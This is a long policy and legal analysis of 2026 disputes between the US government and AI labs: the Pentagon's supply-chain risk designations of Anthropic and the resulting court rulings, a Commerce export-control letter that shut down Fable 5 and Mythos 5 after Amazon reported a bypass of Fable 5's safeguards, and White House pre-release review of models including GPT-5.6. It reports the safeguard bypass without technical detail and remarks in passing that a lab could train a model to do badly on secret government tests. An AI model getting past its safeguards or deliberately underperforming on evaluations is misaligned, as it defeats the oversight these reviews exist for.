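Anthropic filed both cases on March 9. On March 26 Lin blocked the president's directive, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation while the case continued. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. In her final ruling on August 27, Lin decided three main questions in Anthropic's favour.

**Retaliation for speech.** Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions. Michael had written that the company's risk level rose when it began "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and both posts attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and ideology. Nobody in the government had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers. Lin rejected the argument that a contract dispute could not involve speech, citing the Supreme Court's decision in the NRA's case.

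The government had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin thought the government had undermined its own argument, because its lawyers wrote that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said, so signing the clause would not have removed the supposed danger. During oral argument, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

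**Denial of due process.** The government barred Anthropic from federal work without giving it a chance to respond, and Anthropic saw the reasons only after it sued. Lin accepted that officials can act first in a real emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money. But the Pentagon decides when to install a new Claude model, so it could have heard from Anthropic before installing another. She thought an earlier conversation would have corrected the mistaken belief that Anthropic could access a system already in use.

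**An arbitrary and unauthorised decision.** Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert attacks, but Anthropic had stated its position openly in a negotiation. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the record did not show that anyone had considered one, and his notices to Congress discussed none. Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote the risk assessment that regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence, and he wrote it after Hegseth had announced the decision.

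Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled in favor of some agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. Her ruling protected Anthropic from the wider punishment but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from another company.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The challenge to the other designation went to the D.C. Circuit, which refused on April 8 to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case but agreed to move quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. So for most of 2026, a court order protected Anthropic from one designation while the other remained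 in force.

After Lin's August ruling, the government told the appeals court that her decision did not help Anthropic, because the two designations were separate actions under different statutes (MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026)). On September 25 the court ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon, in an opinion Katsas wrote and Rao joined.

Katsas found "ample support" for the view that keeping Claude in the Pentagon's systems posed a risk covered by § 4713. He relied on the restrictions Anthropic trains into the model, the refusals, and the uncertainty after the overseas operation. On due process, he held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

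Katsas agreed with Lin that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company. But he saw "no causal connection" between the advocacy and the exclusion, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic finally refused the clause. Katsas thought Hegseth's "pungent" post was mainly a complaint about that refusal.

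Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free-speech question. At the May hearing she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

### How two courts reached opposite results

The statutes' wording explains part of the difference. An American company with a top-secret clearance is hard to call "an adversary", but it is certainly a "person". "Otherwise manipulate" can also cover more than "subvert", and a judge could stretch it to include a company that openly trains its model to refuse certain tasks. Both courts could therefore be right about the statutes they applied.

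However, every software company designs its product to do some things and not others. If that counts as manipulation under § 4713, an official can designate almost any supplier, and the requirement to find a supply-chain risk no longer limits officials. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for using a dictionary to define key terms when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

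The due-process rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision, issued nine days before hers, about a company the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". That decision required the government to give notice and a chance to reply before applying such a label, unless it showed a particular need for speed. Section 4713 expressly lets an agency delay notice in urgent cases, which may account for the different result. But the urgency is not obvious, because the Pentagon had been negotiating with Anthropic for months and planned to keep using Claude for up to six more months.

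The judges drew opposite conclusions about retaliation from the events of the same week in February, and they applied slightly different legal tests. Once Lin had found that speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway, while Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. When officials have mixed motives, the result can depend on which side has the burden of proof and what it must prove.

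Katsas has the better explanation of why the dispute began. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made it conditional on a contract term. But a contract dispute does not explain why a housing agency had to stop using Claude, or why a military supplier could not use it for unrelated work. Those broader measures are the best evidence that officials wanted to make an example of the company. Lin was reviewing them, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

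On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a prediction on.

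If the ruling stands, the Pentagon will have a stronger threat for its next negotiation. A supplier that rejects a term could lose its own contract and every subcontract in which another company uses its product in Pentagon work. The Pentagon would have to put its findings in writing and send a notice, but this time a four-page memo from the negotiator was enough.

### Lost business and silence

The evidence of lost business is fairly strong, though most of it comes from Anthropic. Before Lin's injunction, more than a hundred corporate customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

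Anthropic predicted that reinstating the measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50% to 100%. The government offered no competing estimate and instead pointed to reports of the company's growth in April and June. Lin gave these reports little weight because her injunction had blocked the measures 27 days after the posts, which probably prevented most of the loss. The estimate of several billion dollars also assumes the full ban, so it is too high for the § 4713 exclusion alone.

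Other companies were harmed too. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude. They also feared that officials might treat them the same way, without findings or a hearing.

After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The exclusion concerns only work for the Pentagon, so a contractor that did this would go well beyond what the law requires, which is the overcompliance Calfee and Craswell describe. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C.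 Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

There is less evidence that anyone stopped speaking. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would "chill" professional debate about the risks of AI. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may now be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Both are predictions. Lin's own finding was about whether the measures would discourage a person of ordinary firmness, so she did not need to identify anyone who had stopped speaking.

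Groups including retired military officers, 149 former judges and Catholic theologians filed fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and Anthropic continued to criticise the government. But no rival frontier lab filed a brief there in its own name, and the OpenAI and Google employees who filed one did so in their personal capacities. The labs may have stayed out because they feared the Pentagon or because they saw no reason to help a competitor.

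### What rival labs accepted

Within hours of the February 27 posts, OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the Pentagon. In an internal memo that the news site The Information published, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". He was describing a competitor on the day his company lost the customer, so his opinion is weak evidence of what OpenAI had agreed to. But if the deal included a safety layer, the Pentagon may have been willing to accept technical safeguards from OpenAI while refusing contractual limits from Anthropic.

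Under Hegseth's January memo, any lab that signed a new contract should have had to accept "any lawful use". The ultimatum probably wasn't the reason, since the memo came more than six weeks before the meeting with Amodei. Hegseth also said at that meeting that his other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If that was true, they had no objection for the threat to overcome. OpenAI's deal came after the threat, but the two sides could hardly have negotiated a military contract in a few hours. The ultimatum may have sped up that deal, and Anthropic's removal made room for a competitor.

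The ultimatum did not work on Anthropic, which kept both limits and lost the Pentagon's business. The threat is more likely to affect later negotiations, when a lab that dislikes a military use must decide whether to object.

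## The export-control letter that shut down two AI models

The Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept a contract clause. In June the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes to fix or withdraw its newest model, according to a source close to the company. Anthropic argued that the problem was minor, and the department responded with a licence requirement that led the company to shut down two models worldwide.

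### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic supplied it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use such models to find software flaws before attackers do.

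Glasswing had already strained Anthropic's relations with security officials. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that the government had approved 111 organisations, many of them abroad, to use an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, and officials suspected that one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

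Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to the company. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

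On Friday, June 12, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Bloomberg (2026), the letter required a licence for any export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". By 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. David Sacks, who advises President Trump, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix or withdraw the model and that he had refused. A senior White House official told Politico about "begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted by IAPP. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Both accounts could be largely true. If Amodei spent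 those calls arguing that the bypass was minor, an official who wanted the model offline that night would have taken that as a refusal.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Officials had serious reasons to worry. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that an earlier Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours in a government test. The Al Habtoor Research Centre quotes him in an otherwise critical account of the government's methods. Fable 5's safeguards were the main barrier between abilities of this kind and the public. An official who heard of a gap in them could reasonably want the model offline before anyone had measured it, because nobody can take back a capability once an adversary has it.

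Officials also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, notes that it was unclear what evidence they had and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter. The government may have had intelligence it could not share, and if the suspicion was correct, even a day's delay could have been harmful.

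Evidence Anthropic later published suggests that this particular bypass was less serious. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found, according to Amazon's report. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result. But it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, which makes an outright falsehood unlikely, and Commerce's letter gave no technical findings.

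The government may also have prepared poorly. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to Anthropic who said the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before the launch and received its approval. If that is right, officials reversed their decision within three days because of one outside report.

### The legal basis for the letter

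The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export controls, which cover software and technical information as well as physical goods. Normally a company checks a public list to see whether it needs a licence to send its product to a particular country. An is-informed letter bypasses that list and takes effect immediately. BIS had never used one to restrict access to an AI model.

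One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), allows BIS to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will end up with a military-intelligence service in China, Russia or one of several other countries, or that someone will use it for work on weapons and other listed military items in support of such a service. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would help with. Under the same rule, officials must start from a presumption that they will deny any licence application, so Anthropic had little reason to expect a licence.

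The second provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It lets the department impose interim controls by informing a single company, but the power applies to technology that the government has identified through a process that involves several departments and a public comment period. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to, according to S&P Global (2026).

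His answer works better for § 744.22, which does not mention a review. Under § 4817, the department would have to show either that the government had already identified this kind of AI as an emerging technology or that an interim control can come before that identification. The second reading is possible, since officials usually take interim measures while a longer process continues. But it would let the department avoid that process indefinitely by never starting it.

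Congress also made export controls unusually hard to challenge in court. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts them from the general laws on how agencies make rules and how judges review their decisions. The exemption covers the "arbitrary and capricious" test, which Coinbase used to make the SEC explain itself. A company challenging an export control therefore has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, and it gains little by showing that their reasons were poor.

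### Is answering a prompt an export?

Even if both provisions covered the models, BIS could require a licence only for an export or a similar transfer. Under *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, an export includes sending an item out of the United States and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export, because the law treats the technology as having gone to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

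BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a "release" as letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals its technology or source code, or passing on either in speech or writing. An engineer in California who shows a Canadian colleague the plans of a controlled aircraft engine has therefore made a deemed export to Canada. Taking the colleague for a flight would not be a release, because a passenger doesn't learn how to build the engine.

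Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues, in effect, that someone using a chatbot is like the passenger. The user sends a prompt to a server and gets an answer, but never sees the source code or the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. BIS explained in 2016 that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown, BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 also treated remote use of software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred.

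In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not already have this power. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, because Congress sometimes passes bills to settle doubts about existing law.

The government would probably reply that a model's answers can transfer its abilities to another model. In distillation, a rival developer puts a huge number of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek do this to its models. The government could argue that if enough answers can transfer the technology, answering prompts is a way of releasing it.

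The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing AI models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, but the rule on deemed exports expressly excludes object code. If object code is not a release even when source code can be reconstructed from it, it is hard to see why a model's answer should be one because it could be used for distillation. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, since sending object code out of the country can still be an export, although those users do not receive the model's object code.

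Distillation also doesn't explain why the order was so broad. It takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks, so a limit on very heavy use would have dealt with much of the danger while letting a Canadian lawyer keep using Fable 5 to draft documents.

Another theory treats certain answers from a model as controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify, whether a person or a model wrote them. This theory is closer to what officials feared. But Lutnick's letter named the models without specifying any type of answer or the controlled items those answers would help someone build. The theory would justify a ban on the whole model only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous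 answers, which was the fact in dispute.

Lutnick's case was strongest against Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, but some of them may also have been best able to repair the safeguards.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal framework "facially plausible" before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". As applied to ordinary users, Bullock's view fits the regulations better, because the department would have had to interpret "release" much more broadly than BIS had in years of guidance to companies.

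### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in Washington and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that the department had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the controls, and other statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It also argued that Fable 5 was "informational material", which § 4817 does not let the department control.

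Unlike the social media users in *Murthy*, Legion could prove that it lost access because of the government, since Anthropic had said publicly that it shut down the models in response to the government's order. But the department withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Legion's lawyer said the lawsuit was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

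Companies therefore still don't know whether answering a foreign user's prompt can be an export. The department can use the same theory again, and it may again avoid a ruling if it withdraws the next order as quickly.

### How the controls ended

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps:

| Date of letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Licence needed for all foreign persons | Licence needed for all foreign persons |
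| June 26 | No licence needed for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees | No change |
| June 30 | No licence needed | No licence needed |

Mythos 5 came back first, even though it had fewer safeguards. Anthropic already limited it to selected organisations, so officials could decide who would have it, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. More than a hundred companies and institutions reportedly qualified as "trusted partners". The government did not publish the list or say how it had chosen them. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's talks with the government had "yielded significant progress", but Axios found it unclear how the company had dealt with the original concerns.

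In the June 30 letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls completely, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. The order had been in force for 18 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported bypass in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did rate the old safeguards so highly, it is harder to see why the department needed a worldwide ban, although a strong system can still have a dangerous gap.

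Anthropic's promises also went well beyond repairing the bypass. It will give the government expanded early access to future models that matter for national security, tell officials quickly about significant new bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* describes such commitments as made in exchange for ending the controls. Anthropic had been working with the government on tests for nearly two years, so it might have agreed to some of this anyway. But it was negotiating while its best products were offline, and the department had never said what would be enough to get them back.

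### What the speed was worth

Jassy spoke to Bessent on a Thursday, and the models were offline by Friday night. Congress had not passed an AI statute that the government could have used instead, and writing an ordinary rule would have taken months. The department relaxed the order after two weeks and ended it four days later. By comparison, the FDIC's requests that banks pause their crypto plans had no timetable. In terms of flexibility, the export-control letter is one of the strongest cases for governing by discretion.

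But the department got its speed from emergency powers under a 2018 statute, and Congress could write similar powers into an AI law. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. Such a law could also include the written reasons and quick court hearing that supporters of legislation want. Mayer Brown also mentions that BIS could have acted publicly under existing rules, by using a temporary category on its control list, known as 0Y521, to tell every developer which technical features would require a licence.

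The order was also much broader than the danger Lutnick described. His military-intelligence provision concerns a short list of hostile or embargoed countries, but he required a licence for all foreigners, including citizens of close allies. One reasonable defence is that a ban on users in China alone would be easy to get around, because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in Canada. That does not explain why Lutnick initially barred Anthropic's own foreign staff, whom the company could identify without checking millions of accounts.

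Lutnick also did not tell Anthropic what it had to do to get the order lifted. According to press accounts, officials at first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say that no developer can currently build these. If both are right, the government spent part of the 18 days asking for something impossible. Just Security suggested that Commerce publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it and the chance that other models had the same weakness. Even a short notice would have helped other labs check their own models.

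Organisations using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their software lost access to it, and the NSA reportedly did too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Some of them probably worked for Anthropic's customers, but they were right that defenders need to find a system's flaws before attackers do, and 18 days is a long time to go without a tool for that work.

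The order may also have done little to keep these abilities from China. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM 5.2, which researchers later found could match Mythos at finding bugs. The security company 360 claimed to have built a comparable tool. The policy section of the Export Control Reform Act states that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when foreign suppliers already offer the same thing.

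These reports do not show that the restrictions were useless. 360 was describing its own product, and a model can be good at finding flaws but worse at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws more effectively than any other model. The argument about Chinese models is therefore stronger against the ban on Fable 5, whose safeguards block most of those abilities, than against restrictions on Mythos 5.

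*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. Officials can ask whether the model gives an adversary something new, or they can restrict any model with a dangerous ability, even if other models have it too. The first approach leads to fewer restrictions, but it requires officials to know what every rival model can do, and they may find out too late. Hoefer thinks either approach is defensible but objects that the government was choosing between them without saying so.

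An administration official told Axios that other models on the market were below the level of Mythos and did not pose the same risk. That criterion would explain why Lutnick acted only against Anthropic, but it fits less well with the reported cause of the order, because weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon, though Sacks denied any connection with that dispute. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which is some evidence that officials were worried about more than one company.

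### Reactions abroad

The shutdown alarmed US allies because hospitals, companies and researchers in their countries lost a product through a decision they had no say in. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too heavily on American suppliers. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

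Politicians who already wanted more domestic AI had a strong incentive to use the episode, so their speeches are weak evidence of a lasting change. Shortly after the G7 summit in June, the Canadian companies Cohere and Bell announced that they would build AI infrastructure run entirely from data centres in Canada, but they had probably been negotiating for some time before the shutdown. Still, a foreign hospital choosing a supplier now has to consider that Washington may cut off its access overnight. That risk remains even though access was restored after 18 days.

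### Would a severity scale have prevented the order?

The claim that an agreed scale for rating bypasses might have made the controls unnecessary comes from one unnamed source, quoted by Axios. After the shutdown Anthropic began drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond tools that are already available;
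- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

If officials had used this scale on June 12, Amazon's finding might have scored low on the first criterion, because weaker models could find the same flaws. It would also have scored low on the second if the bypass was as narrow as Anthropic said. But the two sides disagreed about these facts. Sacks said the bypass made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon". With the scale, officials would have known what to measure, but they would still have needed someone both sides trusted to measure it, and that person could hardly have finished in 90 minutes.

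They would also have needed to agree in advance on the consequences of each score. Hoefer points out that the government already had CAISI to test models but no published standard for which findings would bring which restrictions. CAISI also has a budget of only $15 million a year, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it needs $84 million to do the work in Trump's AI plan. If the companies do most of the scoring themselves, they have an interest in low scores.

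A scale would not have resolved the government's other concerns. Officials would still have suspected Chinese access and distrusted Anthropic over its list of partners. The NSA had also wanted export controls before anyone reported the bypass. With a scale and a trusted tester, the government might well have asked for a quick repair and left the models online. But the claim that the order would have been unnecessary assumes the bypass was the only reason for it.

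A less obvious danger is that companies will report fewer flaws. Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, responsibly told the company about the bypass, and within days the government had shut down Anthropic's product. Some Amazon employees joked that their company had "snitched". There is no evidence yet that anyone has withheld a report, but an agreed scale would make reporting safer because researchers could predict what would follow.

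### Questions from Congress

On June 18 four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the military-intelligence finding was based on, whether the department had tested other models the same way, and who would decide when to restore access. In several questions they asked only for the criteria Anthropic would have needed in order to comply.

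Kessler answered some of them at the July hearing. He denied that the order had been "based on a phone call" and said it rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks. He said he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement.

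Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next lab come forward when its new model review system was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

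## Voluntary review of new models at the White House's request

The voluntary system that Bera asked about grew out of Anthropic's decision to hold back its own model. On April 7, 2026, the company announced Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, and gave it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. By late June, the White House had asked OpenAI to hold back a model too, and officials were approving customers for it one at a time. The White House still maintained that no company needed its permission to release anything.

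### Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access to give software makers time to prepare before the public got such a model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

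About 50 organisations received the model at first. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The count is the company's own and doesn't show how many flaws were repaired, but a limited release can clearly help defenders a good deal.

In late April Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. Members of the administration told the company they disagreed with the plan, according to an unnamed official quoted in Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to concerns about security and computing capacity. The security concern is easy to understand, since every new user is another place from which a spy could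 steal access. The concern about computing is odder, because a supplier normally decides for itself how many customers it can serve, but it would make sense if officials wanted Anthropic to keep capacity free for the government. Some agencies were already seeking access in mid-April, as Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported, while the Pentagon was still trying to exclude the company.

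On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 new members, more than twice the number officials had opposed. It said the expansion followed several weeks of collaboration with the US government and others. Officials had apparently accepted a larger programme, perhaps in return for closer checks on its members. But the two sides seem to have left unclear which members needed approval, because Anthropic later added some that the government had not approved. With a written procedure, the company would have known whether it could add them on its own, and might have avoided some of the distrust that preceded the export controls.

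### The text of the June 2 order

President Trump signed his executive order on frontier models on the day of Anthropic's announcement. Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that must approve drugs before they can be sold, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Trump had called off a signing in May a few hours beforehand, telling reporters the draft "could have been a blocker".

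The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told officials to design a framework within 60 days, by August 1. A developer that chose to take part would be able to do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners.
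3. Work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen important computer systems.

The order covers models based only on their hacking abilities, so a model that could help someone design a dangerous biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is over the threshold, after consulting other officials and using a classified set of tests. The secrecy is reasonable, since a lab that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. But developers can't work out in advance whether the order will cover their models, as they can under California's statute, which sets its threshold in computing operations.

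The 30 days cover only the time before the partners receive the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they can have it before everyone else. Suppose a lab gives the government a model on September 1 and the partners get it on October 1. The lab could release it to the public on October 2, or officials could press for two more months of restricted access, and either would be consistent with the order's text. Officials intervened in GPT-5.6's release during this second stage, between partner access and public release.

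The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause gives officials no new licensing power, but it does not forbid licensing under other laws, contrary to Tech Policy Press's reading, because another section preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a licence for two of Anthropic's models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a lab that thought officials had turned the review into a licence could not sue them for violating the order.

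The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" but points out that it sets up an extensive system, including a government-managed review period before a model's release. The order offers companies no direct reward for taking part beyond good relations with the government, so an official who wants them to take part has to make staying out unattractive.

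### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

OpenAI began showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, around the end of May, before Trump signed the order and the letter that shut down Anthropic's models was sent. It knew it might have to release the model in stages. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

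Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24. One anonymous source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Other anonymous sources said he warned Altman not to release it to the public without prior approval from government agencies, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. OpenAI had just seen what Lutnick did to a competitor, so it would probably have taken either version as a warning.

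Axios' source said officials had intervened because of the model's "Mythos-like" abilities and would treat any model of that calibre the same way. OpenAI's own results lend the comparison some support. OpenAI reported in its June 26 announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that Sol, the strongest of three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "critical" level on its own danger scale. It also conceded that such thresholds can't capture every way someone might use a model, which is close to the government's own reason for caution.

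OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. It had not expected such severe limits or a requirement that the government approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The restrictions covered all three versions, including Terra, which OpenAI described as about as good as its existing GPT-5.5 at half the price. Even so, all three had improved markedly on a second hacking test.

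The company described the arrangement more mildly in public than to its staff. It announced that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. In a memo to employees reported by The Information, Altman wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, also describe customers as needing government clearance.

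OpenAI objected openly but politely. It wrote that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, companies and the people who defend computer systems. It said it was complying because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". A company that felt free to release its model immediately would be unlikely to describe a delay as the best route to a wide release. The explanation is the clearest public sign that OpenAI expected refusal to delay the release longer than compliance would.

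Some of Trump's allies objected more bluntly. David Sacks wrote that the president had been right to favour innovation and that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril," according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

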